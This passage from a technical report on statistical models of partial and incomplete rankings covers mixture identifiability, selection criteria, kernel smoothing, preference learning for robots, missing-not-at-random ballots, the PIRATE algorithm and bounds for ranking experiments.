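The reason is that, with k groups, this example has 2k − 1 unknowns, which are the weight of a in each group and all but one of the group shares. Lists of the top l₁ items supply l₁ independent proportions, and rankings of l₂ items supply l₂ − 1. Zhao and Xia prove that k groups are not identifiable if l₁ + l₂ is at most 2k − 1, where l₂ is 1 if the data contain only top lists.

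The results below apply to two groups and at least four items. The positive results assume that the comparisons or sets cover the items well enough.

| Records | Do they always determine two groups? |
|---|---|
| Single comparisons | No |
| Top-2 lists | No |
| Favourites plus single comparisons | No |
| Rankings of three items | No |
| Top-3 lists | Yes |
| Top-2 lists plus single comparisons | Yes |
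| Choices from sets of two, three and four items | Yes |
| Rankings of four items | Yes |

Rankings of three items can therefore show that a population is divided without always showing what the groups are.

Choices are enough because comparing them across different sets reveals the top two places, even though each choice reveals only a favourite. Someone who picks b from b, c and d either ranks b first among all four items or ranks a first and b second. Subtracting the share who pick b from all four items from the share who pick it from b, c and d therefore gives the share who rank a first and b second.

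Zhao and Xia leave open which records always determine three or more groups. A weaker guarantee allows exceptions, provided that randomly chosen weights and shares would almost never be one. Complete rankings of m items meet this guarantee if there are at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! groups, where the brackets mean rounding down. This allows up to two groups with six items, six with eight and 24 with ten.

Zhao and Xia also propose an estimation method that chooses the shares and weights whose predicted proportions are closest to the observed ones. For two groups, they prove that its estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows, which nobody has proved for EM with general partial orders. In simulations with ten items, it was much faster than a version of EM on large datasets. Their proofs assume that the type of record a person gives is independent of her preferences.

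### Choosing the number of groups

A model with more groups always fits the data at least as well as one with fewer, so analysts use criteria that penalise extra groups. The penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) depends on the number of parameters and people, while the penalty in the deviance information criterion (DIC) depends on how much the fit varies across plausible parameter values.

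Mollica and Tardella compared several criteria on simulated data from one to four groups, with 1,000 people ranking six items. They then shortened some of the rankings at random. With three groups or fewer, both BIC and their preferred version of DIC found the right number at least 91 percent of the time. With four groups, shorter rankings made the task harder:

| Rankings shortened | DIC right | BIC right |
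|---|---|---|
| 16% | 81% | 66% |
| 55% | 76% | 57% |
| 70% | 72% | 55% |

When BIC selected the wrong number of groups, it nearly always selected too few. Mollica and Tardella suggest that its penalty is too severe for short rankings because it depends on the number of people but not on how many items each person ranked. On the car data, BIC selected one group and DIC selected two.

The exact number of groups matters less for prediction. Myers and colleagues simulated five groups and fitted models with one, three, five and seven. Only the model with one group predicted new rankings significantly worse than the others. The number matters more to an analyst who wants to describe the groups, because a model can predict well while splitting one real group in two.

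### When gaps look like opinions

Suppose everyone in a town ranks library > park > pool > theatre, but half the residents are asked only about the first two projects and half only about the last two. If the analyst places the projects a resident wasn't asked about at the bottom of that resident's ranking, half the records start with the library and the park, and half with the pool and the theatre. A model with two groups would fit these records very well, although all residents have the same preferences. If the analyst treats those projects as missing instead, one group is enough to fit the records.

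In the American Psychological Association's 1980 election, 15,449 members voted on five candidates. About 63 percent of the ballots were incomplete, and a third named only one candidate. The estimated number of groups in the whole electorate was ten under Mollica and Tardella's preferred criteria but five under BIC.

The ten-group model passed both overall checks, scoring 0.47 for first choices and 0.58 for pairwise comparisons. But when Mollica and Tardella checked the fit separately for ballots of each length, both scores fell below 0.0001. People who ranked one candidate voted differently from people who ranked several, and a single set of groups and shares couldn't describe both.

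They then fitted a separate model for each ballot length:

| Candidates ranked | Groups |
|---|---|
| One | 1 |
| Two | 2 |
| Three | 3 |
| Four or five | 7 |

Only three of these 13 groups had the same order of candidates as a group in the overall model. Candidate B came first in two of the overall model's ten groups, which together made up 16 percent of the electorate, even though voters at every ballot length put B first less often than any other candidate. None of the 13 separate groups put B first. Mollica and Tardella conclude that the separate groups describe the electorate better.

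The number 13 shouldn't be taken too literally, though. Ballots with one name can support only one group, however divided those voters were. Zhao and Xia's theorem also means top-2 lists don't always determine two groups, and top-3 lists don't always determine three, so other groupings might explain the shorter ballots just as well.

### Letting the number of groups vary

Dirichlet-process mixtures put no limit on the number of groups. They are usually described as if people arrive one at a time, each joining an existing group with probability proportional to its size or starting a new one with probability proportional to a fixed constant. If the constant is 1, the hundredth person has a 1 percent chance of starting a new group before the model considers her ranking. Vitelli and colleagues mention versions by Caron and co-authors for Plackett-Luce groups and by Meilă and Chen for Mallows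 groups.

The results of these models still depend on how different two people must be to be placed in different groups. Mollica and Tardella applied Caron and co-authors' model to their data and got one group for the car customers and 86 for the psychologists. In the simulations with four groups, the model found the right number in 50 percent of cases when few rankings were shortened and in 37 percent when most were. The comparison somewhat favours Mollica and Tardella's own model, because they used the same kind of model to generate the simulated data.

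A latent partial order, like the bishops' hierarchy in the last section, also allows many different rankings. Jiang and Nicholls describe it as a mixture with one component for every completion. But it doesn't suit groups with opposing opinions. The rankings a > b > c and c > b > a disagree on every pair, so the only partial order that allows both has no relations, and it also allows the other four rankings.

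### Smoothing without groups

Kernel smoothing does without groups altogether. Lebanon and Mao (2008), in *Non-Parametric Modeling of Partially Ranked Data*, place a small Mallows distribution around each observed ranking and average them all. For m complete rankings r₁ to rₘ, the estimated probability of a ranking r is

P(r) = (φ^d(r, r₁) + φ^d(r, r₂) + … + φ^d(r, rₘ)) / (mZ),

where d is the Kendall distance and the analyst chooses φ.

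In the evenly divided town, φ = 0.2 gives 34 percent to each of the two rankings that people hold and 8 percent to each of the other four. With φ = 0.7 these figures become 18 and 16 percent, so the division almost disappears. A value that is too small gives almost no probability to any ranking that nobody in the sample reported.

Lebanon and Mao spread a partial ranking evenly over its completions. Their formulas avoid listing all the completions, so the method can handle thousands of items when the records are simple, such as short top-k lists. The method covers bucket orders with an unknown order inside each bucket, but not general partial orders, so it can't use a record like Ines's single comparison.

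Spreading records evenly over their possible completions adds more smoothing. Lebanon and Mao show that this makes the estimates vary less between samples but can pull them further from the truth. They argue that the tradeoff is often worthwhile with many items, even if complete rankings are available. Even spreading can also hide a pattern. Suppose everyone in the divided town names only a favourite, so that half name a and half name c. The method then splits each half evenly between two completions and, before any further smoothing, puts b last half the time, although nobody in the town ranks b last.

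Kernels, which measure the similarity between two rankings, can also be used to test whether two populations differ. The Kendall kernel is based on how many pairs two rankings order the same way. It cannot distinguish the divided town from a population that ranks at random, because in both populations two people agree, on average, on as many pairs as they disagree on. The Mallows kernel can distinguish them. It equals φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs the two rankings order differently. With φ = ½, the average similarity is 0.56 in the divided town and 0.44 under random ranking.

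*On kernel methods for covariates that are rankings* (2016) shows that the Mallows kernel, unlike the Kendall kernel, is characteristic, meaning it can distinguish any two distributions of rankings with enough data. Lomeli (2018), in *Antithetic and Monte Carlo kernel estimators for partial rankings*, extends the Mallows kernel to partial rankings by sampling their completions, and reduces the random error by choosing samples whose errors tend to cancel.

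### Learning several goals and choosing what to ask

Myers and colleagues use a Plackett-Luce mixture to teach robots several goals at once. Each group has a reward function that scores a robot's movements using a weighted sum of features, such as speed and the shelf the robot uses. A movement with reward R has a Plackett-Luce weight of eᴿ. Because the scores depend on features, the model can also rank movements that nobody has seen.

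People rank six movements at a time. The method chooses which six to show by looking for the set with the highest information gain, which is the uncertainty about the ranking they will give minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the true model were known. The gain is high when the plausible models make confident but conflicting predictions.

In the example of the divided town, suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the town is evenly divided or that everyone ranks at random. Asking someone to compare a with c has an information gain of zero, since both answers are equally likely in either case. Asking her to rank all three items gains 0.46 bits on average, nearly half of the one bit needed to tell the two cases apart.

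Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so the method picks one question at a time. Myers and colleagues point out that this can be far from the best sequence in unusual cases. In practice, it worked better than choosing movements at random. They tested it in two user studies:

- **A simulated spacecraft.** Twenty-four people ranked its flights. Before each ranking, the researchers randomly told them to judge either how softly it landed or how long it stayed in the air. The method didn't know which instruction they had received. After nine or ten rankings, it predicted new answers as well as random questions did after 15.
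- **The banana robot.** Thirteen pairs of people ranked videos of a real robot according to their own preferences. The method learned faster at first, but both ways of choosing questions did about equally well after 15 rankings. The saving in data was about 10 percent.

The spacecraft study shows that the method can separate two goals that researchers imposed, which is probably easier than finding natural differences of opinion. In both studies, the model assigned each ranking, rather than each person, to a group. This allows for people who change their minds, but wastes information when they are consistent.

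The analyst also has to set the number of groups in advance, and more groups may require people to rank more movements at once. With rare exceptions, ranking six movements is enough to guarantee that the model can recover two groups. The earlier simulation worked well with five groups, although this guarantee does not cover that case.

### Combining groups or keeping them apart

If different people can have different outcomes, there is little reason to combine the groups' preferences. A car company can advertise design to some customers and price to others, and a household robot can learn where each person wants their bananas kept. Someone who has named only one favourite may not clearly belong to any group, so it is safer to use the probability that she belongs to each group than to assign her to just one.

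A town that can fund only one project has to combine the groups, and the method matters. Take the two equal groups from earlier, with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 4:

| Method | a | b | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of first choices | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.36 | b is last |
| Sum of margins | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three tie |
| Share of first choices in the group that likes the item least | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.14 | b is first |

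The first method suits a decision that depends on how many people get their favourite, while the last suits a town that wants to avoid a project one side strongly opposes. Statistical tests can't determine which of these aims to choose.

The analyst must also decide how much each group counts. Weighting groups by size gives every person the same influence. Giving every group the same weight protects minorities, but splitting a group in two doubles its influence. That is a serious weakness when different methods find from five to 86 groups in the same election.

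Averages weighted by group size depend much less on how the analyst draws the groups. In the psychologists' election, groups that put the winner, candidate C, first made up 30 percent of the electorate in the overall model and 56 percent in the separate models. C's average weight was almost the same, 0.259 in the overall model and 0.257 in the separate models.

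## When comparisons are missing for a reason

The models in the last two sections use the comparisons people gave to predict the ones they left out. Those predictions can be badly wrong if people's preferences influence what they leave out. Suppose 100 residents put the library first on a ballot with three projects, and 60 of them would put the pool second. Many of these 60 see the pool as the library's main rival and leave it off to avoid helping it. Residents who would put the park second have less reason to leave the park off.

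| Second choice | Residents | Leave it off | Write it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Park | 40 | 8 | 32 |

The ballots put the park ahead by 32 second places to 12, although most of these residents prefer the pool.

### Three mechanisms

The missingness mechanism is the process that determines which comparisons are recorded. Comparisons are missing completely at random if this process does not depend on anyone's preferences. For example, this happens when a town clerk draws lots to choose which two projects each resident compares.

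Comparisons are missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded preferences. For example, residents who put the library first might stop ranking early more often than those who put the pool first, but for reasons unrelated to their second choice. Lu and Boutilier's method of choosing questions also creates such gaps, because each question depends only on earlier answers.

Comparisons are missing not at random if the gaps depend on unrecorded preferences. The 48 residents left the pool off their ballots because it was their second choice, which the ballots don't show.

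Dittrich, Francis and colleagues suggest in *Missing observations in paired comparison data* (2012) that missing answers in paired comparisons are mostly either missing completely at random or missing not at random. They therefore use the Bradley-Terry model (Plackett-Luce for two items) for the answers and a second model for which answers are missing.

### When the mechanism doesn't matter

An analyst who fits a probability model can ignore why comparisons are missing if every possible completion of a record was equally likely to leave those gaps. Nakamura, Yano and Komaki (2019), in *Learning partially ranked data based on graph regularization*, define missing at random this way for top-k lists. Their result also requires separate parameters for preferences and for where a list stops.

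Simple counts need a stronger condition than missing at random. Suppose a survey asks everyone to compare the library with the pool, then asks only those who prefer the library to compare the pool with the park. The missing answers are missing at random. If all six rankings are equally common, half the residents prefer the pool to the park, but only a third of those asked do, because people who prefer the library to the pool tend to rank the pool low. A Plackett-Luce model fitted to each resident's whole record allows for this, but a margin calculated only from the answers about the pool and the park doesn't.

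Differences between long and short records sometimes show that rankings are not missing completely at random. For example, in Mollica and Tardella's study of the psychologists' election, people who named one candidate voted differently from people who named several. The rest of their rankings could still be missing at random, because the length of a ballot might depend only on the voter's first choice, which every ballot shows.

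We can't tell from ballots alone whether gaps are missing at random or not at random. The 100 library supporters produced 56 ballots with no second choice, 32 with the park second and 12 with the pool second. The same ballots would result if 73 of them preferred the park to the pool, 27 preferred the pool, and everyone had a 56 percent chance of stopping after their first choice. The project that most of them prefer differs between the two explanations, and more ballots of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

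Nakamura and colleagues try to estimate the mechanism anyway. If each complete ranking of r items has its own probability of stopping at each length, the mechanism has r! × (r − 2) parameters. For the psychologists' five candidates, that is 360 parameters, compared with 119 for the distribution of rankings. To avoid overfitting, they penalise differences in stopping behaviour between rankings that differ by one swap of adjacent items. Their method did better than existing ones when comparisons were missing not at random, and about as well when they were missing at random.

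The penalty can't replace missing information, though. For the library supporters, it favours the wrong explanation, equal stopping chances for both second choices. The method could find the right one only if a restrictive model of the rankings, such as Mallows, made the two explanations fit the ballots differently.

### Who chooses the items?

Sibony and colleagues assume that each person has a hidden complete ranking and that a separate random draw decides which items she ranks. They call this "missing at random", but in this report's terms it is missing completely at random. They consider the assumption realistic when circumstances such as a shop's stock determine the items, and unrealistic when people choose what to rank.

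They also argue that analysing incomplete rankings as such presupposes this independence. Suppose a resident draws two of the four projects to rank, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 from her favourite to her least favourite. Her favourite then appears in 85 percent of such records and her least favourite in 18 percent. If she writes "pool over park", she reveals that she prefers the pool and that both projects are probably near the top of her ranking. An analyst who uses the second piece of information is treating her answer as a partial ranking, because it now provides information about the projects she left out.

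This argument shows what an analyst gives up by assuming independence, but not how wrong the results will be if the assumption is false.

### When an item's place decides whether it appears

Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, examined how methods perform when they ignore rank-dependent coarsening. In this kind of coarsening, a random process selects places in the hidden ranking, regardless of which items hold them. The record gives the order of the items in those places. For example, the process might always select the top two.

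The process that decides which items stay in a ranking must not depend on the items themselves. If it kept the theatre only when the theatre came last, the theatre would lose every recorded comparison, even if most people liked it.

In one example, items 1, 2 and 3 have Plackett-Luce weights of 14, 5 and 1, and each record shows only the order of the top two items.

| Pair | Share who prefer the first item | Share in the records | Records with this pair |
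|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 82% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 15% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 3% |

Item 3 appears only when it has done unusually well, so the records make it look stronger than it is. But in every pair, the better item still wins a majority of the comparisons.

Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that, under Plackett-Luce, the heavier of two items always wins more of their recorded comparisons when each record is a single comparison. Swapping the two items in a ranking that places the heavier one higher doesn't change which places are recorded, so a recorded win for the heavier item becomes a win for the lighter one. The original ranking is more likely than the swapped one because removing the heavier item earlier leaves a smaller total weight to divide by at each step until the other item is removed.

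With enough data, the Copeland method therefore recovers the true order, and so does a Kemeny-style search for the ranking that contradicts the fewest recorded comparisons, though estimates of the weights remain biased. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues did not prove that the Borda count and the Bradley-Terry estimate also recover the order, but their simulations with up to seven items were promising. The Bradley-Terry estimate did slightly better than the other methods on Plackett-Luce data but noticeably worse on Mallows data, where Copeland did best.

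Copeland's guarantee applies only once every pair has been compared enough times. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) points out that items with missing data have fewer chances to win, which lowers their Copeland scores. It scores items by their estimated probabilities of beating one another, and rejects placing missing items at the bottom.

These guarantees do not cover some rankings. Suppose 80 percent of people rank a > b > c, 10 percent rank b > c > a and 10 percent rank c > b > a, and the records show only the second and third places. Item a is left out of the record whenever it comes first, so it loses every recorded comparison, although 80 percent of people think it is best.

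### A more general model of the gaps

*Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings* (Migali, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to more kinds of gaps and more ranking models. In its model, called positional censoring, each person has a hidden ranking drawn from the same distribution. A separate random draw selects pairs of places in the ranking, and the record includes a comparison between two items if and only if their places form a selected pair. The selected pairs must be transitive, so if they include first and second place, and second and third, they must also include first and third.

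| Type of record | Pairs of places compared |
|---|---|
| Favourite only | First place with every other place |
| Top-k list | Each of the first k places with every later place |
| Rank-dependent coarsening | Every pair among the selected places |
| Three best and three worst, listed separately | Every pair within the first three places, and every pair within the last three |

Rank-dependent coarsening can't produce the last type as a single record, because it would also compare the three best items with the three worst.

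Migali and colleagues replace Plackett-Luce with a weaker assumption called complete consensus. It assumes a central ranking such that, if i is above j in it, any ranking with i above j is at least as likely as the same ranking with i and j swapped. Their algorithm requires the strict version, in which the first ranking is always more likely, and also requires every complete ranking to have a nonzero probability. Plackett-Luce with distinct weights satisfies the strict version, as does Mallows with the Kendall distance when φ is below 1.

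The swapping argument then works as before. The central ranking's preferred item wins most of the recorded comparisons in any pair that can appear. The algorithm, PIRATE, uses only this fact:

1. For each pair, calculate the share of recorded comparisons that each item won.
2. Draw an arrow from i to j if i's share exceeds one half by more than a margin of error.
3. Follow the arrows transitively, so that arrows from i to j and from j to k put i above k.
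4. Stop once the arrows determine the top k items and their order. Otherwise, collect another record.

The margin of error is √(ln(3Tn/δ)/N), where T is the number of records, n the number of items, N the number of comparisons of that pair and δ the accepted chance of a wrong result. With 10,000 records, ten items and δ = 0.05, a pair with 1,000 comparisons needs a winning share above 62.5 percent.

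### Why compare pairs directly?

Some methods rank items by how well they do against a common opponent. Migali and colleagues give a three-item example in which this fails. The judge, like Mallows's, starts again if her answers form a cycle, but her error rate varies between pairs. She prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability 0.7, item 2 to item 3 with probability 0.7, and item 1 to item 3 with probability 0.6. The records show only the top two places.

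| Hidden ranking | Probability | Recorded comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 > 2 > 3 | 0.392 | 1 over 2 |
| 1 > 3 > 2 | 0.168 | 1 over 3 |
| 2 > 1 > 3 | 0.168 | 2 over 1 |
| 2 > 3 > 1 | 0.112 | 2 over 3 |
| 3 > 1 > 2 | 0.112 | 3 over 1 |
| 3 > 2 > 1 | 0.048 | 3 over 2 |

In the records, item 2 beats item 1 in 0.168/(0.392 + 0.168) = 30 percent of their comparisons, and item 3 beats item 1 in 0.112/(0.168 + 0.112) = 40 percent. Item 3 therefore looks better than item 2 based on their results against item 1. But item 2 wins 70 percent of its direct comparisons with item 3, so PIRATE finds the right order, 1 > 2 > 3.

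The missing comparisons cause this error. In the complete rankings, item 2 is above item 1 33 percent of the time and item 3 is above item 1 27 percent of the time, so the common-opponent method would have ranked items 2 and 3 correctly.

A version of the Borda count that ranks items by the share of their comparisons they win can put items in the wrong order even when the rankings follow a Plackett-Luce model. Suppose four items have weights of 0.5, 0.49, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the only comparisons recorded from each ranking are first place against second and third against fourth. Items 1 and 2 usually take the top two places, so they are mostly compared with each other, and item 1 wins about 51 percent of its comparisons. Item 3 is mostly compared with item 4 and wins about 97 percent, so it ranks ahead of item 1.

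Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues' version of Borda calculates a separate share for each opponent and adds the shares up. It still puts item 1 ahead of item 3 in this example, so the example doesn't settle their question about Borda.

### What no method can recover

Two further examples show why Migali and colleagues can't drop their assumptions. The first uses a Mallows model that violates complete consensus because it measures the distance between two rankings by the number of items they place differently. If the central ranking is 1 > 2 > 3, φ = ½ and people name only their favourite, then 62.5 percent name item 1, 18.75 percent name item 2 and 18.75 percent name item 3. A central ranking of 1 > 3 > 2 gives the same figures, so no method can tell from these data which item is second.

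In the other example, everyone has the same ranking and names only their favourite. Every record then contains the same single item, so it is impossible to learn the order of the rest.

Some disagreement between people can therefore help in finding the central ranking. If the records show only the top two places, a third item appears only when somebody's ranking differs from the central one. Too much disagreement makes the central ranking hard to find, and at φ = 1 no central ranking exists.

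Even when the ranking is learnable, learning it may take a very large number of records. How hard a pair is to order depends on how often it appears, multiplied by the square of the gap between the two items' winning shares. For a pair that appears in a tenth of the records and splits 60 to 40, this product is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of records needed. To find the whole order, PIRATE must determine the order of every pair of neighbours in the central ranking, because it cannot be inferred through other items. Migali and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method with the same guarantee can do better in the worst case.

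### Testing the algorithm

Migali and colleagues compared PIRATE with Borda, a Bradley-Terry estimate and Rank Centrality, which scores items by a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. For these tests, they removed PIRATE's margin of error and drew an arrow between two items whenever one won more than half of their comparisons. All the rankings came from Plackett-Luce models.

In the first simulation, each record compared a random pair from ten items. All four methods did about equally well, so PIRATE's weaker assumptions barely hurt its performance. In the second, people ordered their three best and three worst of 15 items, with no comparisons between the two groups. PIRATE found the true order, but the other three methods did not, even with ten million records.

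Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues had left open whether the Bradley-Terry estimate can fail under rank-dependent coarsening. The second result suggests that it can. Breaking the records into pairs gives the same proportions as selecting one of those pairs of places at random. The researchers' encouraging simulations had fewer items and didn't include this pattern.

PIRATE had less of an advantage on real data. It learned about as fast as the other methods on film ratings, and did slightly better than they did on the sushi rankings when Migali and colleagues hid all but the top and bottom three places. The "true" film order came from average ratings, which may be biased by which films people chose to rate.

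PIRATE isn't suitable for a divided population. Suppose 60 percent rank a > b > c and 40 percent rank c > b > a, and each record shows only the top two places. Only the minority's records compare b with c, so the algorithm puts c above b, although most people prefer b to c. A few people with other rankings wouldn't change this.

The method also assumes that the places recorded are unrelated to the person's ranking. The library supporters break this assumption, because their chance of stopping depended on which project they ranked second. From their ballots, PIRATE would rank the park above the pool, and more data would only make that result look more certain.

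### Weighting what was recorded

If the town knew how likely each answer was to be recorded, it could correct the library supporters' ballots. Residents who ranked the pool second wrote it down with probability 0.2, so each of their 12 ballots should count as 1/0.2 = 5. Residents who ranked the park second wrote it down with probability 0.8, so each of their 32 ballots should count as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted totals are 60 and 40, which are the true numbers. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. Its main difficulty is that the probabilities can't be determined from the ballots alone.

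In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) applied the method to 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of an online wine retailer in Taiwan. They grouped the wines into categories by region, grape and price. They recorded a customer as preferring one category to another if the customer had bought from the first but not the second.

Chen and colleagues correct for exposure, because customers can compare only wines they have come across. They use each category's features to estimate its chance of being seen, and multiply two categories' chances to get the chance that a customer could compare them. They then weight each comparison by the inverse of that chance. If two categories each have a 50 percent chance of being seen and a third has a 10 percent chance, a comparison between the first two gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, and one between the first and third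 gets 1/0.05 = 20.

These weights are the same whichever category wins, so they change how much each pair influences the model but not the share of wins within a pair. They couldn't correct a bias like the one in the residents' ballots, where the chance of recording a comparison depended on the answer.

Treating "not bought" as "less preferred" is also questionable. A customer may never have seen a category, or may be saving it for a special occasion. If she has bought from 5 of 100 categories, this rule infers 5 × 95 = 475 comparisons, none of which she stated. Placing unranked candidates at the bottom of a ballot is similar but easier to justify, because a voter has the list of candidates in front of her.

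This way of recording preferences also undermines the exposure estimates. Chen and colleagues define a pair of categories as observable when a customer has considered both, but their data contain the pair only when she has bought exactly one of them. The pair therefore counts as unobserved if she bought both, even though she must have considered both, and she counts as having compared them if she bought one and never saw the other.

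The estimates therefore partly measure popularity. Suppose every customer sees three categories and buys from each independently, with 30 percent buying from the first and 1 percent from each of the others. The data will contain a comparison between the first and second for about 30 percent of customers, but between the second and third for only about 2 percent. The method would treat this as a difference in exposure, although everyone saw all three.

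Exposure probably depends on the customer as well as the wine. Someone who searches for Burgundy sees more Burgundy, and Chen and colleagues list search and recommendations among the causes of uneven exposure. Similar wines also tend to appear together. If the same 20 percent of customers see two kinds of Bordeaux, the chance of seeing both is 20 percent, but multiplying the two separate chances gives 4 percent, which makes the weight five times too large.

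The model predicted purchases better than a list of the most popular categories. Chen and colleagues held back one day of purchases from each week and recommended ten categories that each customer hadn't bought before. On average, the recommendations included 9.1 percent of the new categories a customer went on to buy, compared with 7.6 percent for the popularity list. But the comparison didn't include a version of the model without weights, so it doesn't show whether weighting helped. Purchases also depend on exposure, so predicting them well doesn't prove that the model has separated taste from exposure.

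### Bounds instead of estimates

Even when nobody knows why answers are missing, an analyst can calculate the range of results the data allow. Among the 100 library supporters, 12 wrote the pool second and 56 wrote no second choice, so between 12 and 68 percent of them prefer the pool to the park. This range includes the true figure of 60 percent but doesn't show which project most of them prefer.

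*Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (Atsusaka, 2023) extends this idea to experiments. To test whether being listed first on a ballot improves a candidate's average rank, Atsusaka used a survey on Oakland's 2022 mayoral election. He showed respondents ten candidates in random order and let them rank up to three.

Dropping respondents who left a candidate unranked would bias the result, because ballot order may affect whether they rank that candidate. Suppose 40 percent of respondents rank a candidate when she is listed lower on the ballot, and give her an average rank of 1.5. When she is listed first, the same people rank her as before, and another 20 percent rank her third. Her average among those who rank her worsens from 1.5 to 2, even though more people rank her and nobody ranks her lower than before.

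Atsusaka calls this a selection problem and divides people into four groups. Some rank the candidate wherever she is listed, some never rank her, some rank her only when she is listed first, and some rank her only when she isn't. Comparing her average rank when she is listed first with her average rank when she isn't therefore compares different groups of people.

He keeps everyone in the analysis and uses the possible ranks for the missing answers. If a respondent has named three of ten candidates, any other candidate must be between 4th and 10th. Suppose everyone in the example names three:

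| Candidate's average rank | Unranked placed 4th | Unranked placed 10th |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Listed lower | 3.0 | 6.6 |

Being listed first could improve her average rank by up to 6.6 − 2.8 = 3.8 places or worsen it by up to 5.2 − 3.0 = 2.2 places, so the data don't determine even the direction of the effect.

These bounds don't depend on why people stopped ranking, but they do depend on the assumption that each voter prefers every candidate she ranked to every candidate she left out. Atsusaka says this is always true. It is false for Fioravanti and Terzopoulou's voter, who ranked A > C and left out B even though she preferred B to C.

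In the Oakland survey, 169 respondents passed the attention checks, and the bounds on the average effect of being listed first included zero for all ten candidates. Atsusaka also tried to bound the effect on people who rank a candidate only when she is listed first. The method divides the overall bounds by that group's share of the population, which assumes that ballot order doesn't change anyone else's ranking of her. In the example, the share is 20 percent, so the range becomes 19 places better to 11 places worse. With ten candidates, a candidate can move at most nine places, so these bounds don't rule out any possible effect.

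Atsusaka could check the Oakland results because he also asked respondents to rank all ten candidates. In the complete rankings, being listed first had a significant effect for only one candidate, Sheng Thao. But the complete rankings may not be fully sincere either. In his surveys on two Alaskan elections, each respondent saw the candidates in a random order, yet some sequences of ranks down the page, such as 3, 2, 4, 1, were much more common than others. Some people who had no complete ranking to report seem to have filled in a pattern.
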